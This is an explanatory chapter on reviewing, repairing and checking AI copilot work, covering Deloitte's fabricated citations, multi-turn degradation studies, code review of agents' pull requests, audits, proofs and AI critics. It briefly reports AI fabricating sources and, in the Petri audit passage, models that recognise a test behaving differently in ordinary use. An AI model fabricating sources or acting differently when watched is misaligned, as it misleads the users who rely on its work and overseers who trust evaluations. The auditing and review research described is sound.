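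The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to CFO Dive. A few minutes of searching a library catalogue would have shown that the books were missing. The Carney reference would have taken longer to catch, because a reviewer would have had to open the article and compare it with the claim.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later disclosed that it had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, which had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, which a copilot can fabricate as easily as a court case. Nobody checked the results carefully, perhaps because these tasks sound clerical.

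In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". At the department's request, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract price.

Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The barrister in *Ayinde* similarly argued that her legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. The High Court replied that this "entirely misses the point". Deloitte's findings may well be right, since much of the review concerned computer code rather than legal scholarship. But readers couldn't use the nonexistent sources to check the legal discussion.

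Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer oversaw a review of the whole report, and the firm delivered a corrected version in September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version with another corrected one in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, so Deloitte's review had apparently missed something.

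## Repairing an output

Finding a mistake doesn't guarantee a good repair, as Deloitte's twice-corrected report shows. A reviewer who finds one can edit the output by hand, send a correction in the same conversation, start again with a better request, or do the task without AI.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The best way to repair an output depends on why it is wrong. Gordon and colleagues distinguish between a copilot that misinterprets the user's intent and one that interprets it correctly but carries it out incorrectly. It also helps to consider whether the intent was clear and whether the copilot can do the task.

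| Cause | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | A letter states the right deadline rule but works out the wrong date | Edit by hand, or send a correction if the error recurs throughout |
| Misread intent | A summary for the board comes back full of technical detail | Send one correction, or restart if the misreading shaped the whole output |
| Unclear intent | The user asked for revenue without deciding whether it includes tax | Decide, then restart with a fuller request |
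| Task beyond the copilot | A speech tool mispronounces every local place name | Do it by hand or use another tool |

To find the cause of a faulty output, the reviewer can imagine giving the same request to a capable colleague who knows nothing else about the job. If the colleague might reasonably have produced the same output, the request needs revising. Otherwise, the reviewer can ask the copilot which rule or assumption it used. If the rule is right but the result is wrong, the copilot probably applied it incorrectly. If a complete request fails in the same way in a new conversation, the task may be beyond the copilot's abilities.

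Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed small-business workers in Kenya and Nigeria, who between them used all four kinds of repair. A digital marketer kept adding prompts until the response was acceptable, and a sales lead rewrote drafts by hand "to sound like me". The head of an outdoor recreation company got better hiking itineraries by naming the exact destination, but gave up on a tool that couldn't pronounce local names.

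Corrections can also replace one wrong answer with another. A lawyer in the same study asked for the origin story of the Meru people, got a different version after each correction, and had no way to tell which to believe. The interviews are from 2023, and a newer copilot may well get the story right. But someone who can't recognise the right answer still can't find it by prompting alone and needs a source.

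Giving up on a bad draft early takes some confidence. Gordon and colleagues cite a software engineering teacher, Michael Hilton, who noticed that self-confident students quickly accepted or rejected AI suggestions, while less confident students got stuck trying to understand bad code. This is one teacher's impression, but it illustrates how salvaging a draft can take longer than replacing it.

### Symptoms and causes

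The sales manager's copilot reported March revenue of $1,900 instead of $1,500 because order 103 went out in two parcels and the copilot counted it twice. The manager can correct the March total in several ways, but most of them will cause problems in April.

Suppose the company ships three orders in April, each for $300. One is from North and two are from South, and one of the South orders goes out in two parcels. The correct total is $900.

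| Repair in March | March total | April total |
|---|---|---|
| Type the right total over the wrong one | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Delete the second row for order 103 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Remove rows with the same region and amount | $1,500 | $600 |
| Count each order number once | $1,500 | $900 |

Typing over the total also leaves the regional figures wrong, so the March report still shows South ahead. Deleting the extra row fixes March completely, but the copilot's program still counts parcels instead of orders, so the mistake will return the next time an order is split.

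Removing matching rows is worse, because it counts the two genuine South orders as one. A copilot might easily choose this method if the manager writes "remove the duplicates", which describes only the symptom. A better correction states the rule that the program broke: "One order can have several parcels. Count each order once."

The manager can't tell these repairs apart by checking that March now comes to $1,500. She needs to test them on different data, for example by setting every April order to $1. The total should then be $3, and only the last repair produces it.

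### When corrections pile up

The best-known evidence against sending another correction when the first one fails comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests from standard tests, such as a maths problem or a description of a program, into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

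All 15 models did worse when the request was split across several messages than when they received it all at once, by an average of 39%. When one message listed all the pieces, performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explained little of the drop. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled.

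Models tended to guess at details the user had not yet given, produce a full answer too early and keep relying on it after the user supplied the facts. Repeating all the information at the end of the conversation helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59% when the information came piecemeal, 77% with a final recap and 91% when it received the same information as a list in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again with a single request containing everything they have said. Users can ask the copilot to write this summary, but should check it before using it.

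The simulated users were adding information, not correcting a mistake. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested something closer to correction on newer models. Their simulated users added information, changed details they had already given, and switched to related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5% after six changes of all three kinds. Two changed details alone reduced it only to 97%, while two switches of task reduced it to 87.5%.

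This suggests that a user can usually correct a detail and carry on, but should consider restarting if they now want something different. Restarting is also safer than reminding the copilot of the current request. Restating that request in full after each switch raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, but the model reached 80% when given a single request.

Later studies also found that the problem is common, but their results differ on how hard it is to fix. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when requests arrived piecemeal over a conversation, and the models that did best on complete requests weren't always the most robust. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. At least one kept nearly all of its accuracy, and consolidating the conversation eliminated the loss for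 some lookup methods.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to miscommunication between user and model rather than a lack of ability, which fits the models' success on complete requests. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92–100% of their single-message performance. Users of recent copilots may therefore see a much smaller drop than 39%.

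Comparing average times can help a user decide when to stop correcting an output and restart. Suppose a restart, including the new review, takes 12 minutes and works 80% of the time. Restarting until it works then takes 15 minutes on average. A correction takes 5 minutes to send and review, and the first one works half the time. Trying it before restarting reduces the average to 12.5 minutes (5 + 0.5 × 15). But if the first correction fails and a second would work only 30% of the time, trying the second before restarting would take 15.5 minutes on average (5 + 0.7 × 15), so restarting right away is faster.

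### Repairs that break something else

Correcting one mistake in an output can break something that was right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost behaviour that had previously worked, and later rounds rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in rounds that asked the model to handle errors or accept more kinds of input, both of which reviewers often request. After each repair, reviewers should rerun the earlier tests as well as the one that failed.

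Most documents have no tests to rerun after an edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well models preserve a document's content through reversible edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. After 20 edits, the best three of 19 models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

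Each edit took place in a new session, so a long conversation didn't cause the damage. Restarting wouldn't have prevented it, because the damaged document went into the next session.

Most of the harm came from occasional large failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, 6.5% of trials had a serious failure within the first two edits, but 38% had one within 20. A user who carefully checks the first few rewrites and then relaxes could easily miss a later failure. The edits were deliberately complex, so these figures don't apply to fixing a typo. Python code was also almost undamaged. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the share of content preserved by OpenAI's models had risen from 15% to 72% in 16 months.

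It still makes sense to ask for a change to one paragraph instead of a new version of the whole document. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the shortest documents but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Software that highlights every difference between the old and new versions will also reveal changes nobody requested.

### What editing leaves in place

Editing by hand avoids these problems, but editors work on what is already on the page, so they tend to keep the draft's choice of topics and overlook what it left out.

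Suppose a company asks a consultant what to do when its office lease ends. A copilot drafts a memo comparing two renewal offers. The consultant corrects a rent figure, softens the recommendation and improves every paragraph. The memo still doesn't mention moving to a cheaper office, because nothing in the draft prompted the consultant to consider it.

The physicians who left mistakes in the AI-drafted patient replies they edited had a similar problem. Better wording in a reply about a stomach bug couldn't supply the missing diagnosis of diabetic ketoacidosis.

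If the draft answers the wrong question or leaves out a major option, the reviewer should usually restart, even if most sentences are usable. To find smaller gaps, the reviewer can set the edited draft aside and outline an answer from the original request. The consultant would probably write "renew, move or sublet" and notice that the memo covers only renewing.

### Measuring repair in translation

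Professional translators have corrected machine drafts for decades, a task they call *post-editing*. Researchers therefore have a standard way to measure how much repair a draft needed. *Human-targeted translation edit rate*, or HTER, compares the draft with the version a person corrected:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a word or a run of words. The editor should change only what is needed to make the text fluent and accurate. The calculation uses the fewest edits that would turn the draft into the corrected text.

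Suppose a German medicine leaflet tells patients to take two tablets a day after meals, and the machine writes:

> The patient must take two tablets before the meals daily.

A careful editor changes this to:

> The patient must take two tablets daily after meals.

The editor replaced "before", deleted "the" and moved "daily". That is three edits, and the corrected sentence has nine words, so the HTER is 3/9, or about 33%.

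A second editor reads only the English and writes "The patient must take two tablets daily before meals." This takes two edits, for an HTER of about 22%. The draft now appears better only because the editor missed its most serious mistake. If an editor left the draft unchanged without reading it, the HTER would be 0%, the best possible score.

A low edit rate can mean a good draft or a careless editor. Someone else has to compare the final text with the original to tell which. The rate also counts a misplaced "the" and a wrong instruction about medicine equally.

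High editing rates are ambiguous too, because people sometimes rewrite drafts they rate highly, as the ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis did.

### Who repairs agents' code

Pull requests raise the same question as a low edit rate. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually inspected 717 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, 364 of which the projects had merged. The merged ones break down as follows:

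| What happened before merging | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent revised its work after feedback | 7.7% |
| A reviewer added their own changes | 7.7% |
| Neither was visible | 79.1% |
| The record was unclear | 5.5% |

Reviewers commonly intervened over missing tests, configuration or the project's conventions, and less often over what the code was supposed to do. The 79.1% could include excellent code, unread code and code the developer had repaired before opening the pull request.

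The shares also varied greatly between agents. Reviewers gave feedback or made changes on 29 of the 49 merged pull requests by GitHub Copilot, but only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues think this partly reflects differences between projects, some of which have stricter review habits, so the low share for Codex doesn't show that its code was nearly perfect.

Some repairs happen after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific problem introduced by an earlier one. They used an AI judge to identify these fixes, and in a sample that people checked, about 90% of the fixes it reported were real. Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 4.5% received such a fix within 30 days. The odds of receiving one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same projects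 and period (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This seems to conflict with the earlier comparison of Python projects, which didn't find more bugs in agents' changes than in people's. The two studies cover different projects and periods and define bugs differently. A follow-up fix requires someone to notice the problem, so the true share of faulty merges is probably higher than the measured rate, both for agents (4.5%) and for people.

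When an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes and people opened 27.4%. The records don't show how often agents found their own mistakes, because a developer may have noticed the bug and told the agent to fix it.

Within the same project, a pull request that took ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a later fix. Difficult tasks probably explain part of this, since they need more work both before and after merging. Still, a long series of repairs is a good reason to review the result again before accepting it.

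### Carrying corrections forward

A repair is more valuable if it also prevents the same mistake from recurring. The simplest way to do this is to write the correction in an *instruction file*, a text file that the copilot reads whenever it starts work on a project. After repairing the refund code, the developer could add: "Refund periods start on delivery. Use `return_deadline`." Colleagues can read the file, correct it and remove outdated rules.

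Some copilots also store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. This works well for stable habits, such as British spelling, but the copilot can apply a correction too widely. If it stores "count from the delivery date", it may apply that rule to a warranty that starts on the date of purchase. The user should state where a rule applies and occasionally check what the copilot has stored. Even then, the copilot may not follow the rule, so the developer should also add a test that fails if the old mistake returns.

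Developers of AI models can also train a model on how people respond to its outputs. They might treat accepted outputs as good examples, or each edited version as better than the draft it replaced. This can teach a model habits that nobody has written down, but only if people's responses reflect the quality of the work.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents and agreed to share the logs. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into users' commits. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted, corrected or otherwise objected to the agent on about half of their prompts.

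Users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when they wrote it together. But a security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the commits written almost entirely by the agent, so using the share of code kept as a measure of quality in training could be misleading. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more of the code because they examined it less. The sessions also involved different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

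Suppose 20 of 100 outputs contain mistakes and reviewers catch 12 of those 20. They accept the other 88 as "good" examples, but eight of them, about 9%, are faulty. These eight contain the mistakes that looked most convincing to reviewers, so training on them can make a model better at producing errors that people miss. Training on human ratings carries the same risk.

Rejections are also unreliable training data, because a model that learned from all of them would sometimes learn to avoid good code. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating someone else's work or sitting inactive, and the rest had no visible explanation.

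Developers can reduce this noise by asking reviewers why they rejected or edited an output, and by waiting before treating an accepted output as good. For example, if a merged change needs a fix within a month, developers can drop it from the good examples and train on the corrected code instead. Outputs with mistakes that nobody has noticed by then will still be among the good examples.

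## What automated checks and audits can take over

Reviewers can repair only the mistakes somebody notices, and a team that generates thousands of outputs a week can't read them all closely. Software can help in two ways, which are easy to confuse because people call both auditing. An *automated check* inspects one output, for example by running a test suite on a pull request. An *audit* examines the AI system that produces the outputs, or the organisation that builds it. In a review, a person compares one output with what the user wanted.

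| | Review | Automated check | Audit of a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One output | One output | The system's behaviour over many cases, or the way a company builds it |
| Standard | The user's intent | A rule or instruction set in advance | The auditor's list of principles, limits or unwanted behaviours |
| Timing | Before the user relies on the output | Usually within minutes, often before anyone reads the output | Before release, and again after major changes |
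| Who decides | The user, or a colleague | Whoever chose the rule and what happens when an output breaks it | The developer, a customer or a regulator |
| What follows | The user accepts, repairs or rejects the output | The output passes, goes back to the copilot or goes to a person | The developer releases, changes, restricts or withdraws the system |

The biggest difference is the standard. Only a review uses this user's intent, including the parts nobody wrote down.

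A check can also be part of a review. Gordon and colleagues use the term *co-audit* for any review in which a tool helps the person, whether or not the tool uses AI. A test suite helps in this way when a reviewer reads its results, but it replaces the review if the team merges whatever passes.

### Auditing a whole system

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can audit its own AI system before release. The auditors first decide which of the company's principles apply and whom the system could harm. They then find out who is building it and how, collect documents about its data and design, and test it. Finally, they weigh the risks against the principles and plan how to reduce them. The company may decide not to release the system.

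One of the paper's examples is an imaginary company whose photo booths take a picture when customers smile. An auditor would want to know whether the smile detector works as well for older customers as for younger ones. An individual customer is the right person to judge whether it missed their smile on a particular occasion.

Much of such an audit consists of interviews and paperwork, but software can run many of the tests. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another. A researcher writes a short scenario, and an *auditor* model plays it out with the *target* model, simulating the target's users and tools. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A *judge* model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more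 than 170 ready-made scenarios.

Anthropic has used Petri, an AI test tool, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company released version 3.0 of the tool and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover was meant to make the results credible to people who don't trust a developer to grade its own models.

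A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced countermeasures in January, and version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that makes tests more realistic because it can run the model with the same standing instructions and surrounding software as in a real product.

Even a perfectly realistic audit can't show whether a particular output is right. Suppose a company tests its spreadsheet copilot on 5,000 tasks with known answers and requires 95% accuracy. The copilot gets 4,900 right, or 98%, and passes. It may still get the sales manager's request wrong, as when it counted order 103 twice and reported $1,900. A rival copilot that gets 80% right fails the audit, yet it might give this manager the correct total of $1,500, and it would be a mistake to reject that answer because of the audit.

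An audit of behaviour such as Petri's is even less useful for judging whether the manager's total is correct, because a copilot can be honest and harmless but bad at joining tables.

An accuracy audit can still help the manager decide how much to check. If the test tasks resemble the manager's own, the 98% is a reasonable estimate of *w*, the share of usable outputs in the cost model. That estimate could be far too high if the test files never contained split orders.

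### What passing a check establishes

Automated checks do look at the individual output, but each of them covers only part of what could be wrong.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gives the expected answers for the inputs tried | Other inputs, or the expected answers themselves |
| Type checker | Operations receive the kinds of data they accept | Which data they receive, such as the order date instead of the delivery date |
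| Citation look-up | A source exists under that name and number | What the source says and whether it supports the point |
| AI critic | Another model raised no objection | Anything that model overlooks or doesn't know |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the proof covers | Whether that is the property the user wanted |

The agent's refund code would pass a type checker and its own tests even though it counts the 14 days from the wrong date. An AI critic that can read the shop's terms is more likely to catch the error, because nobody has to foresee the problem and write a rule for it. But a critic is less predictable than a test or type checker, and may flag the code on one run and approve it on the next.

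A failed check isn't proof of a mistake either. Citation look-ups, for example, fail on real cases that are missing from the database.

### Proving a property

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee in the table. It covers every input within stated limits, whereas tests try only some inputs. A program called a *proof checker* verifies each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this checking makes writing proofs an excellent job for AI. If the AI invents a step, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

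Proofs about software used to take experts years, so they were practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into precise statements that the program doesn't crash on any input of up to 64 MB. Claude's proofs of these statements came to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

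The proof checker verifies all 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them. Someone still has to read the statement being proved, and "doesn't crash" is a narrow one, since an image library could satisfy it while turning every photograph upside down.

In one case, Claude came closer to proving correctness by showing that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compressed data format, follows the format's published specification. It could do this because engineers had already written down exactly what such code should do. Few people who ask a copilot for a refund page have a specification that exact.

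Without one, a proof can certify the wrong thing. An agent could prove this statement about the refund code for every order and every date:

refund_allowed(order, today) is true exactly when today − order date ≤ 14 days

The proof would be valid, but the code would still be wrong because the shop's terms count from delivery. Suppose the developer notices this and asks for a proof that the shop never pays a refund more than 14 days after delivery. A function that refuses every refund satisfies that statement, so the developer also has to require that the shop pays every refund requested in time. Getting these requirements right takes someone who knows the shop's terms, but reading two sentences is much easier than reading a whole program.

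A proof also depends on its assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, lists the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker itself. Claude's proofs concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they still rely on an accurate description of the processor and the operating system. Keles wants people to name the property someone has proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". That would be a good habit for reviewers too, since "verified" in a copilot's summary could mean many different things.

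Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar argument about a popular demonstration. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express the code of a software toolkit in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show the rest of the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the software. (Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if this part still needs experts.)

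### When code passes its tests but maintainers reject it

Most teams rely on tests rather than proofs. METR has twice examined how well passing tests predicts whether a project would accept an agent's code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent couldn't see the original developers' tests for these tasks, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

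All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests hadn't caught.

The code still had some value. METR estimated that the four passing pull requests needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had typically spent on a task. These are rough estimates by people who didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

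In the second study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that scores solutions with automatic tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

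METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some changes were rejected because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. The tests had therefore missed real faults as well as style problems.

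These results don't rule out agents writing acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Human judgement is also an imprecise standard here. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the change is flawed.

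Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found this to be rare in its sample. Maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task.

Contamination, where test material ends up in models' training data, can also inflate benchmark scores. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified for this reason in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A model that has seen the solutions will do better on the benchmark than on a company's private code. A team's own tests are less likely to have this problem.

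### AI critics

An AI critic can flag problems that are hard to write a test for, such as needlessly long code. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in code from ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into generated code and explained them, which gave the researchers known mistakes to train the critic on (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

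CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports than it did. The contractors therefore still helped, mainly by rejecting bad criticism.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate its models' outputs. Products such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot now apply the same idea to ordinary pull requests. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. They counted how many suggestions with replacement code ended up in the project.

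| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted, approximately | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted, approximately | 73,400 | 11,200 |

Despite their low adoption rate, AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did. However, developers had to read, dismiss or ignore about 73,000 AI suggestions. Whether AI review is worthwhile depends on how quickly developers can recognise a bad suggestion.

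The adoption rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code moved closer to the suggested wording, so a suggestion might not count if the developer fixed the problem differently. Developers may also find it easier to ignore a bot than a colleague. And adoption isn't always good, since the adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human suggestions did.

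People and AI reviewers also commented on different things. More than 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed code by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed a line. Such questions can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, as "14 days from when?" would in the refund example.

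The checks a team gets from AI review could also differ quite a bit by product. Almost all of the sampled comments from Cursor were about defects, compared with about a fifth of those from Claude Code.

In a smaller study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agents' pull requests that received comments only from review bots with those that received comments only from people. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with only bot comments and 68.4% of the 1,176 with only human comments. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review bots should assist people rather than replace them.

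That may be good advice, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. People may comment mainly on pull requests that already interest them and leave the others to the bots. A lower merge rate could also be a good sign, because a bot that exposes bad code should reduce how much of it projects merge.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined 98 pull requests that only bots had reviewed and that projects had closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments contained words linked to serious problems, such as crashes or security holes. They treat the other comments as noise and think it helped cause the closures. But they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. Their method could also classify a useful comment, such as "this counts from the order date", as noise because it contains no alarming words.

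### Using a check to decide what to read

Even an unreliable automated check can be useful if it helps people choose which outputs to read. Suppose a team runs one on 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are flawed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check catches 80% of the flawed outputs and also flags 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer reads the 135 flagged outputs, and 10 flawed ones go unread. Only 40 of the 135, about 30%, are flawed. Most flags are false alarms because sound outputs are so much more common that 10% of them outnumber 80% of the flawed ones.

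Reviewers also miss some of the flaws in what they read. If each review takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of flawed outputs, the team's options are:

| What people read | Time | Flawed outputs caught | Flawed outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 hours | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged outputs | 27 hours | 32 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 hours | 0 | 50 |

With the check, the team catches 80% as many flawed outputs as it would by reading everything, in less than a seventh of the time. Reading the other 865 outputs would take another 173 hours and catch eight more flawed ones, or about 22 hours for each. That is worthwhile only if a missed mistake typically does enough harm to justify 22 hours of reading. It would make sense for drug doses but not for the wording of internal memos.

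The true figure is probably higher than 22 hours, because only about 1.2% of the unflagged outputs contain mistakes, and people tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when they are rare. Reviewers have more reason to stay alert when checking the flagged outputs, nearly a third of which contain mistakes.

However, a check that detects 80% of mistakes can still miss all the serious ones. Suppose a copilot drafts a batch of medicine leaflets, of which 40 contain a misspelling and 10 contain a wrong dose. A spellchecker that flags every misspelling and none of the wrong doses would have a detection rate of 80%. The team should therefore measure the detection rate separately for mistakes that could do serious harm.

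### When the author and the checker share blind spots

A check may do much worse on a copilot's own mistakes than on the mistakes a team used to test it. Suppose a checking model caught 80% of the mistakes that people had planted in a trial. In real use, 30 of 50 flawed outputs might result from misreadings that the checking model is also prone to. If it flags only 12 of those 30 and 18 of the other 20, it catches 60% overall.

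The reviewer now reads 125 outputs instead of 135, and 20 flawed ones pass unread instead of 10. The team might mistake this for an improvement, because the check raises fewer flags and the reviewer finishes earlier. The team would have to read some of the unflagged outputs to discover that more flawed ones were getting through.

The risk is probably greatest when the same model produces and reviews the work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations about an agent's code that an AI reviewer had started, and in 94% of them the agent was commenting on its own work. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence, since models can learn the same habits from similar training data. In Ma and colleagues' attrition task, an AI grader missed the label leakage that most participants had also overlooked.

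Evidence from scientific peer review suggests how similar AI reviewers can be. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models by different developers. GPT-5.2, the best of the three, scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

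But two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two people. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, so the AI reviewers may have agreed only on the most obvious problems. Noticing the same problems also doesn't prove that they miss the same ones. Still, a second AI reviewer will probably add fewer new criticisms than a second person would. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the criticisms the AI reviewers made, which is a good reason to use both human and AI reviewers.

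A second check can be much less useful for triage if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose the team runs a second check, with the same detection and false alarm rates, on the 865 outputs the original check didn't flag. If the two checks fail independently, the second flags 8 of the remaining 10 flawed outputs and about 86 sound ones, which adds 19 hours of reading. If it tends to miss the same flaws and flags only 2 of the 10, the reviewer has almost as much extra reading but can catch at most two more flawed outputs.

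Adding a different kind of check is often better than adding another AI model. In the sales example, a spreadsheet formula that compares the revenue total with the accounts would expose the double counting even if an AI critic rated the copilot's method as correct.

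## Designing copilots whose work can be checked

The sales manager could find the double-counted order by asking how many rows went into and came out of each step. If the copilot displayed those counts automatically, even a manager who suspected nothing might notice that five orders had become six rows. Gordon and colleagues call a feature like this a *co-audit tool*.

Researchers have tested many such tools, mostly in single sessions of about an hour or less, so the results are better evidence of how people use a new tool than of how they use it after a year.

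### Showing what the copilot understood

A user who can't read code can't directly see how a copilot interpreted a request. The copilot can describe its code in words, but the description may also contain mistakes. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) presents a spreadsheet tool that avoids this problem. A language model writes code for the request, and then a program that doesn't use a language model translates the code into numbered steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps and send them back as a new request. The researchers call this *grounded abstraction matching* because the steps show users the level of detail at which the system can follow a request, and because they come from code that the system has run.

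In the paper's example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for each one's average mission length. The code divides an astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions. Space Shuttle missions have names like STS-119, but Apollo and Soyuz missions don't, so astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell. Joseph Acaba flew one mission with "STS" in its name and one without, so the code would give him an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5, an error that is harder to notice than a blank. The translated step shows that the code counts "STS", so the journalist can see the mistake and instead count the commas in each list and add one, which works for every astronaut.

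The translation sometimes changes a request's meaning. When the researchers sent unedited steps back to the model, the new code gave the same result about 85% of the time.

They also ran a study with 24 people. Half used this tool and half used a version that only gave advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps. Everyone completed all three tasks. The group with translated steps averaged about 33 minutes and the other group 28, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the group with translated steps handled failures better. They were better at recognising a partly correct answer, and more often built on it instead of trying something else.

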